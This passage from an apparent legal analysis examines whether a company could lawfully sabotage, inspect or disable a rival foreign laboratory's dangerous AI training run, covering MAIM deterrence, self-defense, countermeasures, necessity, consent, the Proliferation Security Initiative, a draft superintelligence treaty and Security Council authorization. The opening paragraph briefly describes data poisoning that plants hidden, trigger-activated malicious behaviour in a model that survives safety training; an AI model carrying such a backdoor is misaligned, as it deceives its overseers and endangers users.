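Data poisoning is also a poor way to pursue Company A's aim. Kurosaki notes that a model with hidden malicious behavior can act normally until a specific trigger appears, and that the behavior can survive standard safety training. Someone who fears that a laboratory will build an AI it cannot control should not want to make that AI less predictable. Deleting the data or idling the machines would be safer, but many governments treat the resulting loss of function as a violation.

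Some later work has followed Corn and Jensen's article. Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026) mentions a 2025 discussion by an army major of the domestic legal authority for American data poisoning. It also notes that the subject had not come up in the abstracts for a conference on AI and the law of war.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a theory of deterrence in which states do the sabotage themselves. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, reconstructs the argument as follows. The first country to build AI far beyond human ability could dominate the rest. China would rather risk war than accept American domination, so it would threaten to sabotage American projects that came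 too close. The United States would rather limit its AI development than fight China. Both countries would therefore hold back, and neither would sabotage the other's projects as long as they stayed within limits.

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that this would work. Unlike a nuclear launch, AI development advances in small steps and may be hard to see. Sabotage might fail, because the owner can rebuild a data center or move the training elsewhere. It might also provoke war. They note that the 2018 US nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

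A comment under the article, apparently by a co-author of the paper, replies that states can agree on red lines. One possible red line is using thousands of AI systems to do fully automated AI research. The commenter expects that such a project would take months and that rival states could detect and disrupt it.

MAIM is mainly a theory about what states have the power and motive to do, and it does not give anyone legal authority to do it. The United Nations Charter prohibits threats of force as well as its use, so a government that deterred its rivals by threatening to bomb their data centers would have a legal problem even if it never attacked. A threat of milder sabotage would avoid that rule, but it might still break the rule against intervention, which in the African Union's view also covers threats.

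The theory could eventually influence the law. If many governments sabotaged dangerous AI projects, claimed a right to do so, and accepted the same treatment in return, customary international law might come to permit it. Wildeford and Delaney observe that people today see a training run as normal and a missile strike on a data center as unacceptable.

Deputizing a company would make deterrence harder to maintain, because a rival must know who is threatening it and what would make the threat stop. If Company A disabled a Chinese data center, Beijing would have to work out whether Washington had ordered the act, allowed it, or lost control of a commercial competitor.

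### Three possible excuses

A state may be able to justify an act that would otherwise break international law, and the plausible justifications here are self-defense, countermeasures and necessity. Only states can invoke these, so a mandate can let Company A benefit from them only if the United States could have relied on them itself.

**Self-defense** is the only one of these that could cover destruction. Many governments read the Charter as also allowing defense against an attack that is about to happen. Wright said a cyber operation gives rise to self-defense if it causes, or imminently threatens, death and destruction on the scale of an armed attack. France requires the coming attack to be imminent and certain, and rejects force to prevent a danger that might develop later. It also requires that a state be behind the attack, directly or indirectly, with a very narrow possible exception.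 The United States is more permissive than most, because it holds that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defense.

A training run fits none of these descriptions. Corn and Jensen, who are sympathetic to American operations, consider it extremely unlikely that China's development of AI would amount to an imminent armed attack. For self-defense to apply, the laboratory would have to be preparing an attack, for example by training a system that State X's military intended to use against American power stations within days of its completion. If Company A instead fears that the laboratory will accidentally lose control of its AI, many people might die, but the accident would not be an armed attack.

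The best reply is that the United States may have no later chance to act. Some lawyers accept that a state may strike in its last window of opportunity, even if the attack it fears is still some way off. But this argument usually requires an enemy that has decided to attack, so it does not cover a laboratory that is merely careless.

**Countermeasures** are acts that would otherwise be unlawful, taken by a state in response to another state's earlier breach of international law. Wright's main conditions are that the victim must be confident that the other state committed the breach, direct its response at that state, use no force, and do only what is necessary and proportionate to bring that state back into compliance. The victim should normally give notice first, although Britain and France allow exceptions in cyberspace. The African Union has reserved its position on whether countermeasures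 are lawful.

This excuse works only if State X has broken an obligation to the United States. Allowing a dangerous training run is not a breach unless State X has promised to prevent it. If State X agreed in a treaty with the United States to limit training runs and then let the laboratory exceed the limit, the United States might lawfully disable the machines until State X honored the treaty. This is probably the strongest legal case for Company A's third option.

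State X might also have broken the duty of *due diligence*, under which a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of foreign states. France accepts that a failure of due diligence can justify countermeasures. But the duty would apply only if the laboratory were violating a right that the United States already has, and a risky experiment might not violate any such right until it goes wrong. If State X's government stole American model weights, the United States would have a more obvious grievance but, as Kurosaki explains, no clear basis for calling the theft unlawful.

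Even a good case for countermeasures would justify only limited action. Countermeasures must end when the other state complies, and the acting state should choose reversible ones where possible. Company A could suspend a training run on this basis, but it could not destroy the processors.

**Necessity** best fits the fear of an AI accident because it requires neither an attacker nor an earlier breach. It applies when an act is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, and the act does not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state. France accepts necessity for serious and imminent cyber threats short of an armed attack, provided the response stays peaceful. Kurosaki calls the plea narrow and contested.

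In the leading case on necessity, decided in 1997, the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's plea that danger to the environment justified abandoning a joint dam project with Czechoslovakia on the Danube. The judges accepted that a distant danger could count as imminent if it was certain and inevitable, but they found the dangers Hungary feared too uncertain. They also held that Hungary had helped bring about the situation.

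In Company A's case, necessity would apply only if the training run was very likely to cause a disaster and nobody could stop it by asking State X, cutting off supplies or warning the laboratory. Independent evidence would matter a great deal because the only accuser at present is a competitor. The United States would also have to explain why it had not contributed to the danger, since its own companies lead the race to build powerful AI. Necessity might excuse a short interruption in an extreme emergency, but it is a poor basis for a standing mandate because officials would have to prove the emergency separately for each laboratory.

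### What a state can do from its own territory

The *Lotus* judges left states considerable freedom. A government can make rules about foreign conduct and enforce them against people, goods and companies within its reach. The effects may be worldwide even though no official goes abroad.

The United States can use export controls to forbid American companies to sell advanced chips to the laboratory, so that the laboratory cannot get around Company A's refusal by buying from another American firm. The United States also claims authority over some foreign-made chips whose manufacturers used American technology. Export controls can apply to AI models too. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule was the first to restrict exports of advanced model weights, with a presumption that license applications for most destinations would be denied, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

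Sanctions go further by forbidding dealings, often including payments, with a named person or organization. Lawyers call unfriendly but lawful acts of this kind *retorsion*. Braverman stressed that retorsion is always available, so the United States would not need to prove that State X had broken the law. Treaties can still limit it, notably trade agreements, although many of these contain security exceptions.

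Governments can also bring criminal charges, as the United States did in 2014 when it indicted officers of China's People's Liberation Army for hacking. Like the article of the Turkish penal code in the *Lotus* case, such an indictment has its full effect only if the accused comes within the prosecuting country's reach. Kurosaki objects that sanctions and indictments penalize hackers afterward and do not protect what they took. This objection is serious for Company A, because an indictment would be useless after a catastrophic training run.

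A government acts faster when it orders its own companies to do something. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The models became available again on July 1. The department did not need permission from any foreign government because an American company controlled the models.

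The same kind of order could hurt the laboratory if the laboratory depended on an American model to write its code or an American cloud provider to run its training. The order would not stop a laboratory that already had its own chips, staff and electricity. To stop that laboratory, the United States would need help from the government of State X, or from other governments with power over something the laboratory still has to buy.

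## What a coalition of governments can add

The laboratory in State X probably buys from several countries. A Dutch company, ASML, is the only seller of the most advanced machines for printing chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of the best chips. If the Dutch and Taiwanese governments joined the United States in cutting the laboratory off, it would have few suppliers left. None of these governments would need State X's permission.

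A coalition of governments, however large, cannot license Company A to act inside State X. States acting together can confer only powers that they hold, and none of them holds enforcement jurisdiction in State X. The Island of Palmas arbitration depended partly on a similar point. The United States claimed the island because Spain had ceded it by treaty after losing the war of 1898. Huber, the arbitrator, held that Spain could not transfer more rights than it had, and that a treaty between Spain and the United States could not dispose of the rights of the Netherlands.

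Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty creates no obligations or rights for an outside state without that state's consent. Article 35 requires the state to accept any obligation expressly and in writing. A treaty rule can come to bind outside states by becoming customary law, but this usually takes years, and a state that objects from the start can normally stay exempt. A coalition without Security Council backing therefore needs State X's consent to send Company A lawfully into State X, either for a single operation or in advance by treaty.

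### What makes consent valid

Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, the usual statement of these rules, a state's consent excuses an act only within the limits of what the state agreed to. Someone entitled to speak for the state must give that consent, and a president, prime minister or foreign minister ordinarily can. The laboratory's landlord may invite Company A into the building but cannot waive State X's rights, and a local police chief probably cannot either.

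A state must also give its consent freely. In 1939 the Czechoslovak president, Emil Hácha, signed his country over to German protection after Hitler and Göring threatened to bomb Prague. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention makes a treaty void if a state obtained it by an unlawful threat or use of force. Developing countries wanted the article to cover economic pressure too, but the conference that drafted the convention settled for a separate declaration condemning such pressure. If the United States threatened to withhold chips until State X accepted inspections, the resulting treaty would therefore probably stand, but a treaty obtained by threatening to bomb State X's data centers would be void.

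A state has to consent before or during the act, since afterwards it can only waive its complaint. It can also withdraw its consent. The Democratic Republic of the Congo let Ugandan troops operate on its territory in the late 1990s and later wanted them to leave. In 2005 the International Court of Justice held that the permission had not been open-ended and that the Congo could withdraw it without any particular formality.

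Even full consent between governments does not fully protect a company. If State X's foreign minister agrees to let the United States disable the laboratory's machines, the United States does not breach international law, but State X's hacking laws still apply to Company A's engineers until its legislature or a court makes an exception. The laboratory's owners could also sue. The cleanest solution is for State X's police to obtain a warrant and bring the engineers along as technical experts. If State X is a cooperative ally, Company A may have only this modest role, and the American mandate adds little.

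### The Proliferation Security Initiative

Governments have already built a coalition that relies on consent to stop shipments of dangerous goods. In December 2002 a Spanish frigate stopped the freighter *So San* in the Arabian Sea, and a boarding party found 15 North Korean ballistic missiles under sacks of cement. Yemen protested that it had bought the missiles. Two days after the search the United States let the ship go because, as a White House spokesperson admitted, there was "no clear authority to seize" the cargo and no rule against Yemen's buying it (Ahlström 2005, *The Proliferation Security Initiative*).

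The following May, President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative, under which participating states cooperate to stop shipments of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and related materials. Bush had spoken of acquiring "the means and authority" to seize them, but the participants supplied some means and almost no new authority. The initiative's *Statement of Interdiction Principles* (2018), an online edition of the text they adopted in Paris in 2003, commits them to act only as far as national and international law allow.

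A participating government can search ships in its own ports and ships that fly its flag, and it can require suspicious aircraft crossing its airspace to land. On the high seas, only the state whose flag a ship flies can normally enforce law on board. The exceptions include piracy and the slave trade but not weapons trafficking, so other states need the flag state's permission to search a ship for weapons.

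In 2004 the United States sped up requests to search foreign ships by signing boarding agreements with Liberia, the Marshall Islands and Panama, which register a large share of the world's merchant ships. When an American vessel meets a suspect ship, the United States asks the flag state to confirm the ship's nationality and permit a search. The flag state may refuse, or send its own people to do the search. If it acknowledges the request but does not answer within two hours, or four in the case of the Marshall Islands, the United States may presume permission. The flag state keeps the first right to prosecute the crew and confiscate the cargo.

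The best-known success needed even less compulsion. In October 2003 British and American officials suspected that the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship, was carrying nuclear equipment to Libya. They asked the German government for help, the German government asked the owner, and the owner diverted the ship to an Italian port, where a search found parts for enriching uranium. A private company took the decisive step, and it needed no mandate to divert its own ship.

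An agreement on AI could use the same kind of deadline. Governments could agree that when one of them reports a dangerous training run, the host state has a few hours to inspect or object, and that silence counts as permission. A short deadline would suit training runs, which may finish within weeks. The host government could name Company A's engineers as inspectors in advance, and its parliament could protect them from prosecution. The agreement would work only among states that sign it.

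Against a state that does not sign, the initiative's methods can stop only goods in transit, such as chips on their way to the laboratory, and would not always work even then. In 1999 Indian officials confiscated missile parts from a North Korean freighter in an Indian port, but later said they would have let the cargo through if the ship had declared it. A properly declared shipment of AI chips to a lawful buyer would also get through unless the port's own law forbade it. Many states already prohibit some chip exports, but goods passing through are harder to stop.

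Ahlström also objects that the participants involved in an operation decide for themselves which countries and groups are "of proliferation concern", whether or not the target has broken any treaty. This objection would be stronger against an AI coalition, because treaties define and restrict nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but states have no agreed definition of a dangerous training run.

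The Proliferation Security Initiative's *Endorsing States List* (2024) has 116 entries, including the Holy See. China and Russia are not on it, although Russia joined the initiative's core group in 2004.

### A draft treaty that provides for sabotage

The most detailed proposal for a coalition against dangerous AI comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the American research organization that Yudkowsky co-founded. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) provide a complete treaty text with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They concede that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

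The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations, a little below the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus, and a technical body under it would do the monitoring.

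Article XII of the draft, "Protective Actions", lets a party take necessary and proportionate measures to stop a state or anyone else from developing superintelligence, if there is credible evidence that they are trying to or are about to. These measures include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on hardware. Except in emergencies, the party must first try milder steps, such as trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The appeal to the Council is a request for help before acting and gives the target no right of review afterwards. The acting party must publish a statement naming its targets and the conditions for stopping, and it may not use the action as a pretext for seizing territory or changing a government.

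Every Protective Action would go to the Executive Council for review. This safeguard is weaker than it looks because the review normally comes after the machines are broken, and the council's proactive decisions require consensus. A decision to censure a party presumably counts as one of these. If the United States authorized Company A to wreck the laboratory and China objected, the American member could block any finding against its own government. Other parties could complain, but they have no vote. A better draft would exclude the acting state from the vote and, where time allows, require approval beforehand.

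The draft gives the power to act to "a State Party" and does not mention companies as enforcers. The natural reading is that a party could use a contractor as it might in any military or intelligence operation, and would have to treat the contractor's acts as its own. The company itself could not claim rights under the treaty. Anyone who wants Company A to rely on such a treaty should ask for an express clause allowing a party to act through a named private body under its direction, and a promise by every party to protect that body's staff from prosecution.

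Company A would also be regulated under this treaty. Its next large training run would be as illegal as the laboratory's, though it could continue using its existing models. This partly addresses the suspicion that Company A wants to stop a competitor, since it would have to stop too. It would still keep whatever lead it had when the treaty took effect.

### Can the draft justify action against outsiders?

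Scher and colleagues want Article XII to apply everywhere, because a superintelligence built by anyone outside the treaty would endanger every party. Their legal basis is self-defense, which they interpret to include pre-emptive action. For the reasons given above, a training run fits that rule poorly, and a treaty cannot broaden the rule. Article 103 of the UN Charter gives Charter obligations priority over conflicting treaties, so an agreement between the United States and China would not change the Charter's ban on force.

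Under the draft, the parties also promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression or retaliate against it. This provision may matter most in practice, since it would keep the United States and China from fighting over a strike on a third country's data center. But if State X never joined, it has made no such promise, and it could call the strike an armed attack and respond in self-defense.

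Scher and colleagues' commentary on Article XII mentions the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. These examples show that states do such things, but not that the law allows them. A closer legal precedent is Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor, which Israel justified as preventing Iraq from making bomb material. The Security Council condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter, and the United States voted for the resolution.

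The threat could even weaken the treaty. A small state that joined because it feared strikes on its data centers might later argue that its consent was void under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention. That argument would hold only if the threatened strikes were unlawful, which is the question the parties had hoped to settle.

States that leave are a harder case. A party could withdraw on 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters and would remain subject to Protective Actions. The Vienna Convention releases a departing state from further duties unless the treaty provides otherwise. This treaty does, so a former party could still be bound by its promises about chips. A promise made years earlier is much less likely to make bombing lawful over the current government's protest. The commentary cites the sanctions that the Security Council imposed on North Korea after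 it announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but those sanctions rested on the Council's powers under the UN Charter, not on the treaty.

### Regional organizations and Article 53

Some coalitions are standing organizations with their own councils and troops. Chapter VIII of the UN Charter lets these "regional arrangements" handle threats to peace in their area, but Article 53 bars them from taking enforcement action without the Security Council's authorization. Without this rule, a group of neighboring states could take action by majority vote that the Charter forbids each of them to take alone.

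States generally accept that a regional organization may impose economic sanctions without the Council's authorization, as the European Union often does. The need for authorization applies mainly to force. A regional organization could therefore coordinate a refusal to supply the laboratory, but it could not authorize Company A to destroy it.

Governments have not always followed this rule. In 1990 the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), a trade bloc, sent troops into Liberia's civil war without the Council's authorization. Chu writes in *The Forgotten Chapter* that Liberia's recognized government had not consented and that the bloc's founding treaty gave no clear basis for military intervention. Two years later the Council commended the operation. Chu thinks this arguably made the intervention legitimate without making it legal. A coalition that acts without authorization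 in the hope of being commended later takes a large risk, because a permanent member can veto the commendation.

Those who act on a coalition's decision may also differ from those who make it. Nigeria and a few neighbors carried out most of the intervention in Liberia, and the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, sent a peacekeeping force to Georgia in the 1990s that consisted entirely of Russian soldiers. An operation that Company A conducted under a regional mandate would be American in much the same sense.

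Members can also consent in advance to intervention on their own territory. The African Union's founding treaty gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state to stop war crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity, and leaves the decision to an assembly of all the members. In 2016 the assembly considered sending troops to Burundi and decided against it. Lawyers disagree about whether the Union could intervene without the Security Council's authorization. An AI treaty could similarly list the triggers for intervention and leave the decision to an assembly of all its members.

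### Kosovo, 1999

In 1999 a coalition used large-scale force without the target country's consent or a Security Council mandate. Yugoslav and Serbian forces were fighting ethnic Albanian separatists in Kosovo, then a province of Serbia, and by September 1998 the fighting had driven more than 230,000 people from their homes. The Security Council had declared the situation a threat to peace under Chapter VII of the UN Charter but had not authorized force, and Russia and China made clear they would not agree to it. After peace talks failed, NATO, the North American and European military alliance, bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days from March 24, until the government withdrew its forces from Kosovo.

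Two days into NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, Russia proposed a Security Council resolution demanding that it stop. Only three of the Council's fifteen members voted for it. The Council's refusal to condemn the bombing did not authorize it, though NATO's defenders have cited the vote as tacit approval. The three NATO members with vetoes could have blocked the resolution anyway.

In 2000, the Independent International Commission on Kosovo, an expert group proposed by Sweden's prime minister, called NATO's intervention "illegal but legitimate". The commission judged it illegal because the Security Council had not approved it, and justified because diplomacy had run out and the bombing freed most of Kosovo's people from long oppression. The commission proposed principles for closing this gap between law and legitimacy, including that economic or territorial goals cannot justify an intervention.

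The main objection is that the phrase lets the intervening states judge their own case. Any coalition that is strong enough to act and sure enough of its cause can call its breach legitimate, while weaker states have to keep the rules. In April 2000 the Group of 77, then 133 developing countries, rejected the supposed right of humanitarian intervention as having no basis in the UN Charter. The commission's defenders can reply that a rule requiring everyone to stand by during a massacre would soon lose its authority. This reply is strong for Kosovo, where observers had documented ongoing abuses, but weaker for a training run, whose harm is still only predicted.

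### State X inside the treaty, then outside it

Suppose State X has joined a treaty like the draft and the laboratory plans a run above the limit. State X must then stop the run. Another party can demand an explanation, which State X must give within five days, and can ask the Executive Council for an inspection. If the council agrees, State X must open the site within 24 hours. Company A's engineers could be among the inspectors, but both State X and the state that requested the inspection must approve the team. State X could reasonably turn down a competitor's employees.

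The draft is less clear about secret inspection. It lets parties monitor each other by "national technical means", an arms control term that traditionally meant spy satellites, and its definition of the term includes "cyber" capabilities. The United States could argue that State X had therefore agreed to let others look inside its computers. But the same article requires parties to respect generally recognized principles of international law, and governments disagree about whether those principles allow secret entry. Negotiators should specify in the text whether it is allowed.

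The legal case for disabling the machines would be strongest here, because State X's acceptance of Article XII would add advance consent to the argument for countermeasures. Destroying them would still be legally doubtful. State X's government could object at the time that it no longer consented, and many lawyers would give that objection more weight than its earlier acceptance when the act is a use of force.

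If State X never joined, the treaty changes none of its rights. The parties can still cut off the laboratory's supplies and offer State X incentives to join, such as access to monitored computing. Without State X's consent, only the Security Council could permit Company A to enter the laboratory's computers, no matter how many governments sign the mandate.

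## Whom the Security Council has the power to authorize

On about forty occasions since 1950, the Security Council has authorized others to enforce its decisions. It has usually authorized states, sometimes regional organizations, and once the UN Secretary-General together with states. It has never authorized a company to do so. Whether it could is less clear, because the Charter neither mentions companies nor excludes them.

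### Why the Council relies on others

States never signed the agreements described in Article 43, which were part of a larger plan in Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Article 45 requires Members to hold air force units ready for urgent action, and Article 47 creates a Military Staff Committee, made up of the permanent members' chiefs of staff, to give strategic direction to the forces made available to the Council.

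In 1947 the committee reported that its members disagreed about basic points, including whether each permanent member should contribute forces of the same size, as the Soviet Union wanted. Some lawyers concluded that the Council could not use force under Article 42 without the agreements. The International Court of Justice rejected a similar argument in *Certain Expenses*, its 1962 opinion on the cost of peacekeeping, holding that the missing agreements did not leave the Council powerless in an emergency.

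The Council authorizes willing states to act as a substitute for these forces, and lawyers still disagree about whether this counts as enforcement by the Council in the Charter's sense. *Legal Restraints on Security Council Military Enforcement Action* treats it as enforcement but concedes that it may be a hybrid. The distinction could matter to State X because the only exception to the Charter's protection of domestic affairs is for the "application of enforcement measures under Chapter VII" (United Nations, 1945). If authorization is not enforcement, State X could claim that the protection still applies, but this claim would probably fail because states have accepted the practice for so long.

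Sievers and Daws (2023), in *Multinational Security Support mission in Haiti as latest Council authorization to States*, explain why the Council keeps authorizing states to act. Some crises call for more force than a UN peacekeeping mission could use, some countries can deploy faster than the UN, and some host governments do not want a mission under UN command. Company A would rely on the argument about speed. But Sievers and Daws also quote former Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali, who called authorization a "double-edged sword" because states may claim the UN's approval for measures the Council never had in mind. That risk would be greater if the authorized party competed with its target.

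### Who is to act under Articles 39, 41, 42 and 48

Only the Council can make the finding that Article 39 requires. Article 41 leaves more room. It lets the Council decide what measures "are to be employed", but does not specify who must employ them, and says the Council "may call upon" Members to apply them. Read literally, calling on Members is optional, so the Council could choose someone else. The article's examples include interrupting "other means of communication", which closely matches cutting the laboratory off from the internet. The power to decide on measures also covers secret inspection, and temporarily disabling the machines if that does not amount to armed force.

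Article 42, which covers destruction, lets the Council take "such action by air, sea, or land forces" as is necessary, and says this "may include" operations by the forces of Members. Members' forces are again given as an example, so the text does not expressly exclude others. However, the drafters expected all the forces to come from Members under Article 43, so they had little reason to say that nobody else could supply them. It is also a stretch to call a company's engineers, or the AI system they run, an air, sea or land force.

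Article 48 is the hardest provision for Company A to overcome. It assigns the action required to carry out the Council's decisions to "all the Members of the United Nations or by some of them", as the Council determines. Its second paragraph lets Members act through international agencies to which they belong, but Company A is not such an agency. It could be argued that Article 48 covers only action the Council *requires*, whereas an authorized party may choose not to act. That argument is reasonable, but it would be odd if the Charter limited the Council to states for compulsory tasks yet let it choose anyone for voluntary ones.

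### The wording from Korea to Libya

In June 1950, while the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings, the Council recommended that UN members help South Korea repel the North's invasion. Ten days later, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 84 (1950)* recommended that they put their troops under an American-led command, which could fly the UN flag. In another resolution that July, the Council welcomed offers of relief from non-governmental organizations and asked the Secretary-General to pass them to the command, which would decide what Korean civilians needed.

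In the Southern Rhodesian oil case, the UN Security Council authorized a single government to act. *Resolution 221 (1966)* let Britain stop tankers bound for the port of Beira, in Mozambique, and arrest one named ship, the *Joanna V*, if it unloaded there.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 678* (1990) set the pattern for most later texts. It gave Iraq until January 15, 1991 to comply with the Council's demands, above all to leave Kuwait, and authorized the states helping Kuwait to use force after that date if it did not. Two years later, the Council responded to famine and fighting in Somalia with *Resolution 794* (1992), which refers to "the offer by a Member State", an American offer to lead a force that would protect relief supplies.

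The two most recent cases in the table differ in whether the host government's consent was needed. To fight piracy off Somalia, the Council's *Resolution 1816 (2008)* let foreign navies enter Somali waters only if the Somali transitional government had given their states' names to the Secretary-General. In 2011 the Council authorized action against Libya without its government's consent, and any Member could take part by notifying the Secretary-General. The vote was ten in favor with five abstentions, according to a United Nations press release (2011). The Council ruled out a foreign occupation force, but states later disputed what else it had allowed.

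| Resolution | Operative words | Addressee |
|---|---|---|
| 83 (1950), Korea | "Recommends that the Members of the United Nations furnish such assistance" | UN members |
| 221 (1966), Beira | "to prevent, by the use of force if necessary" | The British government |
| 678 (1990), Kuwait | "Authorizes Member States co-operating with the Government of Kuwait" | States in the coalition |
| 794 (1992), Somalia | "authorizes the Secretary-General and Member States cooperating to implement the offer" | The Secretary-General and participating states |
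| 1816 (2008), piracy | "enter the territorial waters of Somalia" | States that the Somali government has named |
| 1973 (2011), Libya | "Authorizes Member States that have notified the Secretary-General" | Any state that gives notice |

According to Sievers and Daws, all but four of the resolutions use the word "authorize". In the other four, the Council recommended action in Korea, called upon Britain to act in 1966, and endorsed operations in Macedonia in 2001 and Sudan in 2004.

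*Enforcement action by Member States authorized by the Security Council* (2023), a fuller list from The Procedure of the UN Security Council, collects the operative words of authorizations from 1950 to October 2023. The Council addressed these to states, groups of states, the forces of one state (usually France), multinational forces and regional organizations, but never to a company.

One entry on the list closely resembles what Company A wants to do. In 2016 the Council authorized Member States to "acquire, control, transport, transfer and destroy" Libya's remaining chemical weapons. The head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the international body that polices the ban on them, identified which weapons the authorization covered. An AI resolution could similarly have an inspection body identify a dangerous cluster of processors and authorize states to disable it.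 Company A would then have no part in choosing the target, where its interest as a competitor does the most harm. However, the Libyan government supported the removal, and a treaty already banned the weapons.

### The Secretary-General, regional organizations and inspectors

The Charter gives the Council a textual basis for each kind of addressee that is not a state. Article 98 lets it entrust functions to the Secretary-General. In Somalia, the Council authorized both the Secretary-General and the participating states to act, but the Secretary-General had no troops. The Council told them to arrange a unified command together, and an American general led the force.

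Article 53 covers regional organizations. In 2006 the Council authorized IGAD, a bloc of East African states, and members of the African Union to set up a protection and training mission in Somalia. In 2007 it authorized the European Union itself to deploy troops in Chad and the Central African Republic. The UN's *Security Council Decides States, Regional Organizations May Use 'All Necessary Means'* (2008) reports that the Council also extended the piracy permission to regional organizations, six months after first giving it to states. All these organizations consist of governments, which remain bound by the Charter when they act together.

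The Council can also create its own bodies under Article 29. After the Gulf War, in Resolution 687 (1991), it set up a Special Commission to inspect Iraq's biological, chemical and missile programs and supervise the destruction of banned items, and gave the nuclear part of the work to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Governments lent the commission many of its experts. The commission may be the best model for inspecting the laboratory, because Company A's engineers could serve as experts on loan while a UN official decided where they went and what they reported. But in early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission's work to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government, and State X would suspect from the first day that a rival company's engineers were spying.

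### The Board of Peace for Gaza

In November 2025, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2803 (2025)* endorsed President Trump's plan for ending the war in Gaza and welcomed the Board of Peace (BoP), which is to run the territory's transitional administration. The resolution authorizes "Member States working with the BoP and the BoP" to establish an International Stabilization Force that may "use all necessary measures", so the Board holds the permission alongside the states. *UN Resolution 2803, the Board of Peace, and the Limits of Transition* (Southey, 2025) describes both the Board and the force as novel.

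The Board is not a state, and the resolution does not treat it as a UN organ. The plan annexed to the resolution makes Trump chair and names Tony Blair, the former British prime minister, as a member, along with heads of state whom Trump had yet to announce. Company A's lawyers could argue from this that the Council already empowers bodies with private individuals as members.

The Board is a weaker precedent for authorizing a company than it may seem. The Council welcomed it as a body with "international legal personality", meaning that it can hold rights and duties under international law as treaty organizations do. A company normally has only the personality that one country's law gives it. States also supply the troops, and the Council acknowledged that the parties to the conflict had accepted the plan. The resolution omits the usual phrase "acting under Chapter VII", although the Council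 did determine that the situation in Gaza threatened regional peace.

Another paragraph, more useful to a company, lets the Board and its participating states establish "operational entities" with legal personality and authority to do business where needed. These entities can handle administration, reconstruction, public services and "any such additional tasks as may be necessary". One of them could presumably be a corporation, or hire one. A different paragraph governs the use of force and authorizes only the stabilization force to use it. Still, governments could copy the structure for AI by founding a board, which the Council would authorize and which would create or hire an operating body staffed by Company A.

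Critics of the resolution focused on its vagueness. The United Nations' *Security Council Authorizes International Stabilization Force in Gaza* (2025) reports that thirteen members voted for it while China and Russia abstained. China's representative called the text "vague and unclear" on the structure, composition and terms of reference of both the Board and the force, and Slovenia's asked for clear terms of reference. In the UN's summary of the debate, no member objected that only a state or an established organization could hold such an authorization. This slightly supports Company A's case, but members who wanted the ceasefire to last had good reason to avoid a constitutional argument.

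### Private organizations in Council resolutions

The Council's resolutions do name companies, but usually as contributors to the problem the Council is addressing. The 1966 resolution on Beira names the Companhia do Pipeline Moçambique Rodesias because oil might flow through its pipeline to the Rhodesian regime. The 2011 resolution that authorized force in Libya also listed the Libyan National Oil Corporation among the bodies whose assets states had to freeze.

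The closest the Council has come to empowering private organizations was in Syria. In July 2014 it authorized the UN's humanitarian agencies "and their implementing partners" to bring in aid through four named border crossings and across the front lines. They had to notify the Syrian government but did not need its permission. Polackova Van der Ploeg (2020) explains in *The Functional Threshold* that the partners included non-governmental groups such as the Syrian American Medical Society, and that the Council explicitly gave them a right. The Council restated this authorization in each of the next four years.

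This is the best precedent for Company A's second option, secret inspection. The Council let private organizations enter a state's territory without that state's consent, which a coalition has no power to authorize. However, the aid groups coerced nobody and brought food and medicine to people who wanted them. They worked as partners of UN agencies, and the Council identified them by role, not by name. None of this would be true of a company that searched a rival's computers, unless the resolution gave it a UN agency to work for.

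### Duties and powers

The Council has gone much further in imposing duties on private parties than in giving them powers. Polackova Van der Ploeg describes demands the Council has made of rebels, militias and political leaders since the early 1990s. In 2013, for example, it demanded that Syrian opposition groups not develop, acquire or use chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

The International Court of Justice considered this practice in its 2010 advisory opinion on Kosovo. Kosovo's leaders had declared independence from Serbia in 2008, and the General Assembly asked whether the declaration was lawful. One issue was whether the Council's 1999 resolution on Kosovo had forbidden it. The judges observed that the Council had often made demands on actors other than states and intergovernmental organizations, including earlier demands on the Kosovo Albanian leadership. They said that whom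 a resolution binds depends on its text and circumstances in each case, and concluded that this one had not bound the leaders who declared independence. Polackova Van der Ploeg stresses that the Court never questioned the Council's competence to bind private parties.

So the Council could probably order the laboratory in State X to stop its training run, but it usually regulates businesses through their governments. Borlini's *The Security Council and Non-State Domestic Actors* (2021) surveyed the 758 resolutions that the Council adopted under Chapter VII between 1990 and 2019. The Council placed direct duties on armed groups and individuals, but mostly regulated corporations through states or through schemes such as the Kimberley Process, which keeps diamonds that finance rebellions out of trade. Resolution 1540 of 2004 likewise placed every duty on states, requiring them to pass and enforce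 laws to keep weapons of mass destruction away from private groups.

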